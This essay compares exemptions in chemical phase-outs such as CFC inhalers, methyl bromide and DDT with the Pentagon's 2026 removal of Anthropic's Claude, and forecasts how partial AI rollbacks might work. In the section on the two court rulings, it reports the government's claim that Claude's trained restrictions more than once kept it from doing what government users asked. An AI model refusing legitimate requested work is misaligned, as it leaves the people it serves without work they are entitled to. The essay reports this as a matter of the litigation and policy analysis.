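The March memo allowed use to continue beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down*. A military unit that wanted an exemption had to meet three conditions:

- It needed Claude for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations.
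- "No viable alternative" existed.
- It had submitted a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

Only Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who signed the memo, could approve a request. The April memo presumably kept the clause, since Breaking Defense found only one important difference between the two memos.

Like the Montreal Protocol's Decision IV/25, the clause required the applicant to prove that the use was necessary and that no substitute was available. The plan for reducing risk resembles the treaty's condition that users first cut their emissions. Neither CBS News nor Alper's Reuters article reported a limit on how much Claude an exempted unit could use, a sunset date, or a definition of "viable". An official in a hurry might consider a rival model viable even if it missed more of the relevant intelligence, while the analysts who had to use it might disagree.

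The exemption was user-judged in that the department ruled on its own needs, with no outside panel, but a unit could not exempt itself, just as Swedish dentists needed an agency's approval to use amalgam. The risk here was that units would request too few exemptions, whereas the usual worry is that users will grant themselves too many. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and Davies would have had to approve exceptions to her own order, so a unit with a good case might have hesitated to ask.

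The memo also reversed the usual order of a phase-out, in which critical uses go last. Davies told officials to give priority to systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Those were also the systems most likely to qualify for an exemption. This order makes sense given the harm the department said it feared. A model that fails or refuses a task does the most damage in a critical mission, whereas a gram of CFC does the same damage whether it comes from an inhaler or a can of hair spray.

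There appears to be no public record of anyone requesting or receiving an exemption. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, had told Reuters in March to expect "a flurry of waiver requests". Requests may have gone unreported, since the memos themselves were internal and reached the public through the press. If the October announcement was accurate and complete, no exemption was in use by then.

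In April, Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it around then. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest removed the old ones. It is unknown whether Davies approved this or whether the department thought the ban didn't apply.

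### How difficult the removal was

A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American in March that installing a different model is easy. The surrounding work was slow because a replacement had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified system, and staff had to rebuild each connection to other software. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

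She also worried about users' habits. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice. A new model makes different mistakes, so for a while they might look for the old errors and miss the new ones. No published study has checked whether this happened.

Replacements were available almost immediately. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

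Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the best-known progress report. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him telling reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the workloads had moved. He said that all the work on Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago" and that the remaining workloads would follow by the end of September.

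According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), however, the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for data analysis in the week before the October announcement. BBC News Mundo reports that the department used Claude for this kind of work through the Maven system.

Both accounts could be partly true. Michael did not say what his 90 percent measured, and 90 percent of contracts could be a quite different amount of work from 90 percent of users or computing tasks. The main Maven system may also have switched while some commands kept an older version running. But Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that called the company a risk, so he had an interest in reporting an easy transition. The BBC's sources are anonymous, and some had already left the military. Together,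 the accounts support only the conclusion that most of the work had moved by September and that some of it, possibly in Maven, took until the last days.

### What users thought of the replacements

Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. This is second-hand praise from the official in charge, and he offered no measurements.

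Two officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously were discussing something else, the new GenAI.mil platform for unclassified work. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at any document until staff had run it through AI. The other paid for Claude at home and could use it to finish in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems.

The official blamed the platform for the replacements' poor showing in the second comparison. Users of GenAI.mil could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), connect the models to other software or use them inside their email. Claude would presumably have been just as limited there. None of these accounts compares Claude with its replacements on the same classified task, so it is unclear whether intelligence analysis got better or worse.

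Michael identified one clear mistake, the Pentagon's reliance on a single model. He said this would have been a problem even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The department now uses several suppliers, which should make the next replacement easier.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

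On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract. The record did not show which less drastic measures the department had considered. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

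On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for finding a security risk. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The rulings can coexist because the laws differ. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the same risk from "any person", which is much easier to apply to an American supplier.

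The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A model can refuse a task without its maker's help, so Lin's evidence does not fully answer Katsas's concern. But one of the incidents in the government's briefs involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one built for national security work. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. If so, the concern about refusals applies at least partly to its replacements.

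Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials, including two national security advisers, supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

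Neither ruling did much to change the removal. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, and MeriTalk reported then that Anthropic remained excluded from defence contracts but could work for other agencies. Lin's ruling left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Even if Anthropic ultimately wins, the department does not have to resume using Claude.

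### Replacing a supplier is not withdrawing a technology

The department replaced Claude in a little over seven months, from the order of 27 February to the announcement of 5 October. Drug companies needed many years to replace CFCs in inhalers, and the search for an unleaded aviation fuel has lasted more than three decades. The Pentagon's task was much easier because several companies already sold models that did roughly the same job, and the department could approve them itself. A closer chemical parallel would be a government that barred one manufacturer's methyl bromide but let farmers buy it from other manufacturers.

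What remained after the phase-out therefore depends on whether one counts the use of Claude or the use of AI in general. If the October announcement is right, the department stopped using Claude entirely. The military kept using AI throughout, and its use has probably grown. It now has models from several companies instead of one, and iNews24 reports that its use of OpenAI's tools has increased.

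Even the restrictions that started the dispute partly survived. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

Withdrawing the technology would have meant handing the intelligence reports back to human analysts in wartime, which the department never attempted. Without a rival model to switch to, many units could also have claimed exemptions in good faith on the grounds that they had no viable alternative.

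## What decides how large an exemption is and how long it lasts

The availability of substitutes seems to explain only part of how long an exemption lasts. It may explain why the Pentagon gave up Claude about seven months after the order to remove it, while American pilots still burn leaded fuel thirty years after the ban on it for cars. Rival AI models were ready, and a rival 100-octane fuel was not. But Spanish and American strawberry farmers grew the same fruit under the same treaty, and the Americans kept their methyl bromide exemption about nine years longer.

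Methyl bromide has two rows in the table below because the Parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted it twice, under different rules.

| Exempted use | General ban | Who judges need | Cap | Sunset date | Residue | Years from ban to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers | 1996; 2010 in developing countries | The Parties, with a panel's advice | Yes | Yes, with each authorisation | About 1% of mid-1980s CFC production | 20 |
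| Methyl bromide, critical uses | 2005; 2015 in developing countries | The user's government for market disruption, the Parties for the rest | Yes | Yes, with each authorisation | About 31% of US and EU baselines in 2005; no good world figure | 21 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | As above, but never applied to this use | Each government | No | No | Under 15% of all former use | Continuing after 21 |
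| DDT against malaria | No single date; treaty in force 2004 | The country using it | No | No | About 70% of 2001–2007 use; no good figure for use before farm bans | Continuing after 22 |
| Dental amalgam | 2034 | The dentist | No | No, only a review around 2037 | No figure yet | Not yet begun |
| Leaded aviation fuel | 1996, for US road vehicles | Nobody has judged it | None on volume | Goal of 2030 (2032 in Alaska), not yet binding | About 0.3% of former lead emissions from road vehicles and aircraft | Continuing after 30 |
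| Claude at the Pentagon | February 2026 | The department's chief information officer | None reported | None reported | No good figure; apparently zero by October | No known exemption; removal took about 7 months |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. The table compares use with former production for inhalers, but compares emissions for aviation fuel. The percentages also depend on the base year. PAN Europe, a campaign group, puts the EU's critical-use allocation for 2005 at roughly 27 percent of 1993 consumption, whereas the official figures put it at about 23 percent of 1991 use.

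### The inhaler share, worked out

The inhaler figure is among the firmest in the table. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a data series from the fluorocarbon industry, lists five CFCs. In 1986, the year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, their production came to:

350,148 + 398,363 + 196,614 + 19,101 + 11,818 = 976,044 tonnes

The European Commission put the use of CFCs in inhalers at some 10,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s:

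10,000 / 976,044 = 1.02 percent

Production in 1985 was 917,291 tonnes, which would make the share 1.09 percent. British industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the UK Parliament, total 1,045,000 tonnes for 1986, which would make the share 0.96 percent.

The amount used in inhalers is less certain than world production. *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005), a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, puts inhaler use at 15,000 tonnes a year for 1987 to 2000. That would be 1.5 percent of world production, so "about 1 percent" may be a little low.

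### Do exemptions last as long as substitutes are lacking?

Claude and high-performance aircraft engines fit this explanation well, and the inhaler exemption also began with a real shortage of substitutes. According to APCTT, a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific, hundreds of millions of patients relied on CFC inhalers in 1996 and had no CFC-free replacements. That slightly overstates the shortage, since some alternatives were already on sale.

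The explanation works less well for when the inhaler exemption ended. The treaty's experts had already been too optimistic in 1997. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/7*, which covered exemptions for 2007 and 2008, records their later forecast that a worldwide phase-out would be achievable by 2010, but the last authorisation was for 2015. These experts probably knew more about the substitutes than anyone else, but their forecasts were still off by years, partly because Russian factories lacked money for equipment and Chinese demand kept growing.

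In other cases, a lack of substitutes doesn't fully explain why use continues. More than half of American piston aircraft could fly on 94-octane unleaded fuel, yet nearly all still use leaded 100LL. British dentists still use amalgam, though they can buy the composites that replaced it in Sweden.

How long an exemption lasts also depends on what the regulator counts as a substitute, even when the available products are the same. While drafting its rules for inhalers, the FDA noted that some companies were unlikely, for economic reasons, to reformulate their products. If the agency had waited for a CFC-free version of every drug, the exemptions for those products might never have ended. It therefore proposed that from 2005 it could also end a drug's exemption if other CFC-free products fully met the needs of the patients who had been using it.

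### Do caps, renewal and the burden of proof shorten them?

Methyl bromide is the closest case here to an experiment, because it was exempted both with and without a cap. The total authorised for critical uses, which was capped, fell to zero in 21 years, while quarantine use, which was not capped, hardly changed for two decades.

The Ozone Secretariat (2019) reported that the United States and some other countries had reduced quarantine use by half or more, saving about 3,500 tonnes, but that growth elsewhere had offset these cuts and kept the total steady. A shrinking worldwide cap would have prevented this. New Zealand's use rose by 66 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to the Science Media Centre, before the national regulator decided to phase the gas out by 2033. Stricter national rules have since cut the country's use sharply.

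The Stockholm Convention also distinguishes DDT's open-ended "acceptable purpose" from "specific exemptions". According to the convention's *Specific Exemptions*, these normally expire five years after the ban on a chemical takes effect. Once no country remains registered for a specific exemption, none may register for it again.

The Stockholm Convention's *Decisions* records that all the original specific exemptions became unavailable after 17 May 2009, except those for PCBs, a family of industrial oils. Later exemptions for endosulfan (an insecticide), pentachlorophenol (a wood preservative) and short-chain chlorinated paraffins (plastic additives) ended when nobody was registered for them. By contrast, the Parties concluded in 2005 and again in 2011 that DDT users might need to continue using it, and countries that leave the DDT register may return.

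Governments may choose time limits for uses they already expect to end. Importers' demands and insecticide resistance would probably have kept quarantine treatment and DDT in use for some time under any rules, so some of the difference in how long exemptions last must come from the uses themselves.

Even good rules don't guarantee that an exemption will be small or short. The American critical-use exemption for 2005 was larger than the country's actual use three years earlier, despite the cap. Time limits can also be extended. In 2025 South Korea obtained four more years, until June 2030, for firefighting foams containing two banned PFAS, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records. IPEN had opposed the extension, arguing that fluorine-free foams work just as well.

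The need to renew an exemption seems to matter most late in its life. In 2005, American officials had little trouble defending exemptions for thousands of growers. By 2024, Canada had to justify 2.85 tonnes for one nursery to the rest of the world, and it promised not to ask again. Countries don't have to make such a case for an exemption that continues by default.

### Do organised users decide?

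The best evidence that organized users get larger or longer exemptions comes from American growers who used methyl bromide, who had protection from Congress and an unusually large exemption. Pilots' groups have also defended access to leaded fuel, and the dental federation got a phase-out date for amalgam only a year earlier than it had asked for.

But Europe has organised farmers too. One difference was that the European Commission cut the growers' amounts again after the Parties had approved them. Lobbying may have mattered less in Europe because an additional body, less close to the growers, could refuse their requests.

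This explanation doesn't fit DDT well. Its main users are public health programmes, its only recent producer is an Indian state company, and the strongest argument for keeping it is that some mosquitoes survive other insecticides. The explanation fits Claude even less well. Military commands are powerful users, and many depended on the system, but their own superiors decided to remove it.

Inhalers also complicate the explanation because drug companies were on both sides of the exemption debate. GSK wanted a narrower exemption because it already sold a CFC-free product. No single company stood to gain as much from a methyl bromide ban, since the substitutes included other fumigants, steam, plastic film and growing without soil. This may help explain why the growers met so little commercial opposition.

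One can nearly always find a lobby on the winning side afterwards, which weakens any explanation based on influence. Such explanations seem most useful for showing why some exemptions start out so large. The last small uses, such as Canada's nursery, have more to do with local difficulties in replacing the product. Between those two stages, renewal rules probably matter most.

### A deadline can create the substitute

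A ban can itself bring substitutes into existence. AFEAS recorded only 189 tonnes of HFC-134a production in 1990. By 2000 the figure was 132,013 tonnes, while production of the five CFCs had fallen to 36,124 tonnes. Most of the new gas went into refrigerators and car air conditioners, but the exempted inhaler manufacturers also adopted it, so the ban on other users helped create the industry that supplied them.

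Work on substitutes can begin before a harmful chemical has an end date. Researchers developed new malaria insecticides while DDT had none, and Chinese companies built plants with gold catalysts before the Parties had fixed one for mercury. In an interview for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, therefore went too far in arguing that companies have no incentive to produce safer alternatives unless a rule restricts the harmful ones.

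Her argument is stronger for the adoption of substitutes than for their invention. The lower-lead aviation fuel 100VLL and the first CFC-free inhalers show that an approved substitute may not displace the old product until a government requires the switch.

Funding helps make a deadline credible. In developing countries, users had replaced 91.5 percent of controlled methyl bromide use by the 2015 deadline, which TEAP attributes largely to investment projects run by the Montreal Protocol's agencies. These countries could also copy methods that richer ones had already tested. By contrast, IPEN's *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025) estimated that only 30 percent of Parties were on track to stop using PCBs by 2025, a deadline the Stockholm Convention had set in 2001.

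A deadline meant to move people to a substitute can also leave them without one. Primatene Mist users, for example, lost their inhaler years before its replacement was ready. A deadline can speed up a company that has a workable product, but it cannot make a regulator approve that product.

### Do exemptions grow after a ban?

UV-328 is an additive that protects plastics and paints from sunlight, but it can harm the liver and affects hormones. In 2023 the Parties to the Stockholm Convention listed it for elimination, with exemptions for a few uses. While the treaty's expert committee was reviewing UV-328, the airline industry said it was already moving to alternatives for its tapes and adhesives. The industry was wrong, and UV-328 later turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries.

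Ethiopia then asked the 2025 meeting for a new exemption for aircraft. No country had ever reopened a listing in this way. Each plane contained 8 or 9 grams of the chemical, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, so 4,000 planes would hold at most about 36 kilograms. World production had exceeded 1,000 tonnes a year.

The dispute was therefore mainly about precedent. IPEN (2025) objected that the aerospace industry had taken part in the review from the start and had several chances to raise the problem or test alternatives. It argued that a late exemption would put companies that had already switched at a disadvantage and discourage others from trying. It also pointed out that nobody had applied before the EU's November 2023 cut-off date to keep using UV-328 in the European Economic Area.

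The lack of applications is weaker evidence than it looks, because EU authorisation covers the use of a substance in Europe, not its presence in imported finished parts, and the industry evidently did not know what some of its parts contained. But IPEN is right about incentives, since an industry that expects the Parties to grant it an exemption later has less reason to check its supply chain in time.

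The exemption the Parties granted covers only use, so it does not allow new production, and it expires by the end of 2030 at the latest, according to the United Nations' notice of the amendment (2025). The end date matches the EU's position, recorded by EU Monitor, that the exemption should be as short as possible and last no more than five years. Countries that use the exemption must report every year. The Parties also "strongly" urged one another not to add exemptions by this route again, but this does not bind future meetings.

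At the same 2025 meeting, governments granted more exemptions before the new bans had begun. They listed the insecticide chlorpyrifos with 22 exemptions (Down To Earth, *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*, 2025). They also added many for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of plastic additives, and some of those exemptions could last until 2041. The expert committee had considered many of the requests unnecessary. The EU asked governments to stop bypassing the committee, although it had itself sought exemptions for defence uses.

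Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* cites an IPEN analysis that found 18 chemicals or chemical classes added for elimination in 2001–2011 and only eight in 2012–2022, with more exemptions in the second period. Industry had largely abandoned the first chemicals before the treaty banned them, but it still uses the recent ones in window frames, wiring and vehicles, so the change does not necessarily show weakening resolve.

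The number of exemptions and the quantity of the product can also move in opposite directions. Total quantities fell under the Montreal Protocol's two capped exemptions, partly because the Parties tried to prevent growth. They told governments to avoid increasing methyl bromide for critical uses except in unforeseen circumstances. When they granted China its last CFCs, they asked governments to consider banning the launch of new CFC inhalers, even approved ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Use could grow more easily where no cap applied, as with methyl bromide on New Zealand's logs and, until 2009, DDT in Africa.

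### The case for exemptions and IPEN's case against them

An exemption can keep a ban from failing or being delayed. AFEAS recorded 145,612 tonnes of CFC production in 1995 and 79,718 in 1996, when the ban took effect in developed countries. A one-year delay caused by a dispute over inhalers might have added as much as 66,000 tonnes of production, more than inhalers would use in six years at 10,000 tonnes a year.

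Countries can also opt out of a ban. Several had opted out of the entire UV-328 listing because they were waiting for aircraft that contained it. India and nearly 20 other countries must accept each new ban before it applies to them. Refusing a small exemption may therefore keep a country out of the ban and leave a much larger use unrestricted.

The other argument is that exemptions protect people who depend on the product and who usually had no part in creating the hazard. An asthma patient cannot wait five years for a new inhaler, and malaria killed hundreds of South Africans in the epidemic that followed the country's switch away from DDT.

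IPEN would prefer no exemptions for newly listed chemicals. It argues that alternatives exist for every use of chlorpyrifos and that more than 50 countries have already banned it fully or in part. If governments insist on exemptions, IPEN wants them to be narrow, clearly defined and limited to five years at first. It also wants industry to prove with data that it cannot switch to substitutes, and it wants a date for taking the chemical off the market and labels or other markings that show where the chemical is.

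The history of certain brominated flame retardants supports the demand for markings. In 2009 the Parties allowed products containing them to be recycled without requiring anyone to identify those products. The chemicals spread through recycled plastic, and developing countries ended up with large stocks of contaminated goods. Even a short exemption can do lasting harm if nobody records where the substance goes.

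IPEN's fallback is more convincing than its first choice. It resembles the 1992 essential-use test, under which countries eventually phased out CFC inhalers. The history of DDT is a reason not to refuse all exemptions. IPEN wanted all thirteen countries still on the DDT register to leave it by the end of 2025, without first checking whether the mosquitoes in each country were resistant to the other insecticides.

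### The missing cases, and one that finished

This comparison includes only cases where somebody granted an exemption or wrote a clause for one. It leaves out bans that worked without exemptions, such as the Parties' 2022 listing of PFHxS, another PFAS, and bans that governments abandoned because they could not agree on exemptions. It therefore cannot show how often a phase-out needs an exemption, or how often refusing one would have done harm.

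Six cases are also too few to show which explanation is right. The two capped exemptions that have ended were both under the Montreal Protocol, which had an expert panel and a fund as well as caps. Any of these could explain why the exemptions ended. Three exemptions in the table are still running and the one for amalgam has not started, so nobody knows how long these four will last.

Leaded petrol for cars is a useful check because its phase-out is complete. Filling stations in Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP, which had campaigned for this since 2002. No treaty set a common end date, so countries could keep selling it without having to show that their motorists needed lead.

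American drivers could buy unleaded petrol in the 1970s, but the last country to switch, Algeria, did so more than forty years later. A hazard can therefore remain in use long after a good substitute exists. A phase-out without exemptions can also be slow, since Algeria stopped using leaded petrol 25 years after the American ban, a gap five years longer than the inhaler exemption.

How long an exemption lasts may also depend on how quickly owners replace the equipment that needs the substance, a factor the other explanations leave out. Leaded petrol suggests this, although choosing a successful phase-out as the example introduces a selection bias of its own. New cars with catalytic converters could not run on leaded fuel, so demand for it shrank as drivers replaced their old cars. Small aircraft stay in service much longer than cars, so waiting for owners to replace them would take decades.

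## What the record predicts for withdrawing AI from some uses and keeping it in others

Leaded petrol disappeared partly because new cars could not run on it. Nothing similar is forcing offices, hospitals or armies to stop using AI, so a society that wanted to depend on it less would have to withdraw it deliberately. In a partial rollback, a government ends some uses of AI and allows others to continue, most likely those whose sudden end would endanger lives, security or basic services.

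### Why withdraw AI at all?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence as AI takes over work that institutions now need people to do. They argue that this could happen without a single transformative advance or the sudden seizure of control by an AI system that most early accounts of an AI catastrophe imagined.

Governments have to listen to citizens to some extent because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need them as workers and customers. If AI does the work and its owners pay most of the taxes, leaders risk much less by ignoring the public. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible, because the AI is cheaper or better at the task and an organisation that holds back risks losing to one that doesn't. Firms that profit can then lobby for rules that let AI spread further.

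Kulveit and colleagues want societies to moderate the growth of AI's influence and strengthen human influence. Removing AI already in use goes further, but it is a natural step for anyone who thinks dependence on AI has gone too far.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A rollback would interrupt that progress. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, governments might never order a rollback, because the officials responsible for the decision would themselves rely on AI.

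Other supporters of restrictions worry more about a sudden disaster. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), US senator Bernie Sanders fears an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. People who share this fear will want AI out of weapons laboratories and power grids first, while those who fear a slow loss of influence may care more about ordinary jobs and public offices.

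### Police and soldiers under the EU's AI Act

European law already contains a small version of a use-by-use ban. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prohibits a handful of practices. Since February 2025 these have included police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, for example software that compares faces in a live camera feed with a watch list. Police may still use it when "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

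- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass a law that allows this. The police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority, and they must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. In an emergency they can start at once but must request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they have to stop and delete the results. They report each use to two national regulators, and the European Commission publishes yearly totals.

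This is a fairly strict exemption. The police must justify each use to somebody outside the police, who decides whether to allow it, and each use is limited in time, place and the people it covers. But no rule caps the number of permissions a country's judges may give in a year. The exceptions also have no expiry date, although the Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Police can also search recorded footage after a significant delay, because the Act regulates such searches as high-risk but does not ban them.

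The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It doesn't require an army to show that it needs a system, get permission to use it or report what it does with it. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators had limited room to decide otherwise. The exclusion still resembles the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide, which has no cap, no end date and no outside review of whether the use is needed.

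### A bill that bans by capability

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would classify AI mainly by what a system can do, and much less by what people use it for. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban developing or deploying such a system, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

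The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. To give an idea of the scale, 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in 29 days:

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to develop or market such systems.

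The sponsors' summary lists no exceptions for the armed forces, medicine or any other use. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. Systems could continue only if they are below the threshold and show none of the bill's "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design nuclear weapons.

Those traits may cover today's models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that one of them is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a model with that capacity, even internally, so on that reading a hospital would lose today's models however badly it needed them. Whether the ban would reach the armed forces depends on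 who counts as a "person". American courts presume that the word excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in a 2019 patent case involving the Postal Service.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also draws the line by capability. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while keeping safe current applications available. A separate bill from Sanders (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. That would work more like a phase-down, since it would limit computing capacity without choosing between uses.

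A ban based on capability can be written without deciding which uses are essential, but arguments about that would probably return once the ban began to hurt somebody. Doctors, generals and network operators would ask for a different threshold, for charters or for exceptions, and Congress or the new department would have to judge their needs without a test.

### Prediction: exemptions will gather in defence, health, infrastructure and cybersecurity

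One premise is that the deciding body will ask whether a use protects health, safety or the functioning of society, as the Parties to the Montreal Protocol have done since 1992. The other is that withdrawal would do quick and visible damage in these fields. A patient without an inhaler can be in trouble within minutes, whereas a thinner ozone layer harms people slowly, and nobody can identify the people harmed. Staff at a hospital or power company who suddenly lost an AI system they relied on could make a similarly urgent case for an exemption.

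In defence, the government that writes the exemption is also the user. The EU excluded military AI from its AI Act, and at the 2025 chemicals meeting it sought defence exemptions even as it asked other governments to stop bypassing the expert committee.

Cybersecurity defenders would argue for an exemption on different grounds. Attackers would ignore a ban, so defenders would say that they cannot give up a tool that attackers keep. Their need would depend on how attackers adapt, much as the need for DDT depends on which insecticides mosquitoes can survive. While the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model.

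The prediction depends heavily on how the exemption test is worded. When the Parties allowed exemptions to avoid "significant market disruption", they approved methyl bromide for turfgrass and smokehouse ham. An AI law with similar wording would probably exempt banks, software companies and any other industry that could document its losses.

The Pentagon case is a poor test of the prediction, although it also seems to count against it because officials told staff to remove Claude from the most critical systems first. They were replacing one company's model with another's, so they never had to ask whether that work could be done without AI. Few commanders would probably have said it could.

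### Prediction: exemptions that users judge for themselves will last longest

Users who judge their own need can avoid the cost of switching to a substitute, and they never have to persuade anyone else to renew their exemption. DDT spraying and quarantine fumigation, where each government judges its own need, have continued for more than twenty years. The two exemptions that needed repeated approval from other governments, for CFC inhalers and for critical uses of methyl bromide, have ended.

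AI would probably strengthen this tendency. An expert panel can visit a strawberry nursery and compare it with nurseries in other countries. But outsiders would need access to secret work to judge whether an intelligence agency could do without a model, and the agency would hold nearly all the evidence about how well its analysts worked before they had it.

Some of that difference comes from the uses themselves, so a fairer comparison would follow similar uses under different rules. The EU may provide one. Police there need a judge's permission to use live face recognition, while security services can use it for national security without that permission.

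Exemptions that let users judge their own need can also shrink early if the product becomes unattractive, as methyl bromide did for New Zealand's exporters and amalgam did for Swedish dentists once the costs changed. If insurers charged hospitals more for relying on AI, some hospitals might decide they did not need it.

### Prediction: governments will protect the supply for exempt uses

Once a ban removes most customers, suppliers may no longer find it profitable to serve the rest. The remaining users are likely to be well organised, and they can truthfully describe a shortage as a danger to the public. Legislators may then require continued supply, as Congress did when it required airports to keep selling leaded aviation fuel. The government may also be able to compel the supply of AI under existing law. In February 2026, the Pentagon considered using the Defense Production Act to make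 Anthropic supply Claude.

The chemical record supports this less well than the other predictions. Of the cases, only aviation fuel has a legal duty to supply. Inhaler companies had to find a willing CFC producer themselves, and the makers of methyl bromide in the United States and DDT in India have planned to stop production.

With AI, the timing would depend on the cost of new models. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $10 billion to develop a model that earns $20 billion, and exempt uses bring in 5 percent of that revenue, or $1 billion. Once the model is built, the company can keep running it for exempt users as long as $1 billion covers chips and staff. But that revenue would not recover another $10 billion spent on a successor. Governments would therefore feel little pressure to protect the supply at first, but much more once the old model fell behind those of rival countries.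 They might then pay for its replacement themselves, putting public money into developing a technology they had just restricted.

### When a few uses carry most of the risk

If exemptions leave 5 percent of a chemical's emissions in place, about 5 percent of the harm remains. But the share of AI use that remains after a rollback may be a poor measure of the remaining risk, because the same model can do much more damage when connected to a power grid than when drafting advertisements.

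Suppose a country has 100 AI uses of equal size that together carry 100 units of risk. It exempts 5 of them as critical, and those 5 carry 60 units. Each critical use then carries 60 / 5 = 12 units and each of the others carries 40 / 95 ≈ 0.42, which makes a critical use 28.5 times as risky as an ordinary one.

| Policy | Risk removed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| End the ordinary 95 uses and leave the critical 5 as they are | 40% | 60% |
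| End nothing, but halve the risk of each critical use | 30% | 70% |
| End the ordinary 95 uses and halve the risk of the critical 5 | 70% | 30% |
| For comparison, a chemical with 5% of use exempt and equal harm per gram | 95% | 5% |

Ending 95 percent of uses removes only 40 percent of the risk, because the 5 critical uses carry the other 60 percent. Halving the risk from those 5 would remove 30 percent and let all the other uses continue. If the critical uses carried 90 percent of the risk, a rollback that exempted them would remove at most 10 percent and would hardly be worth the trouble.

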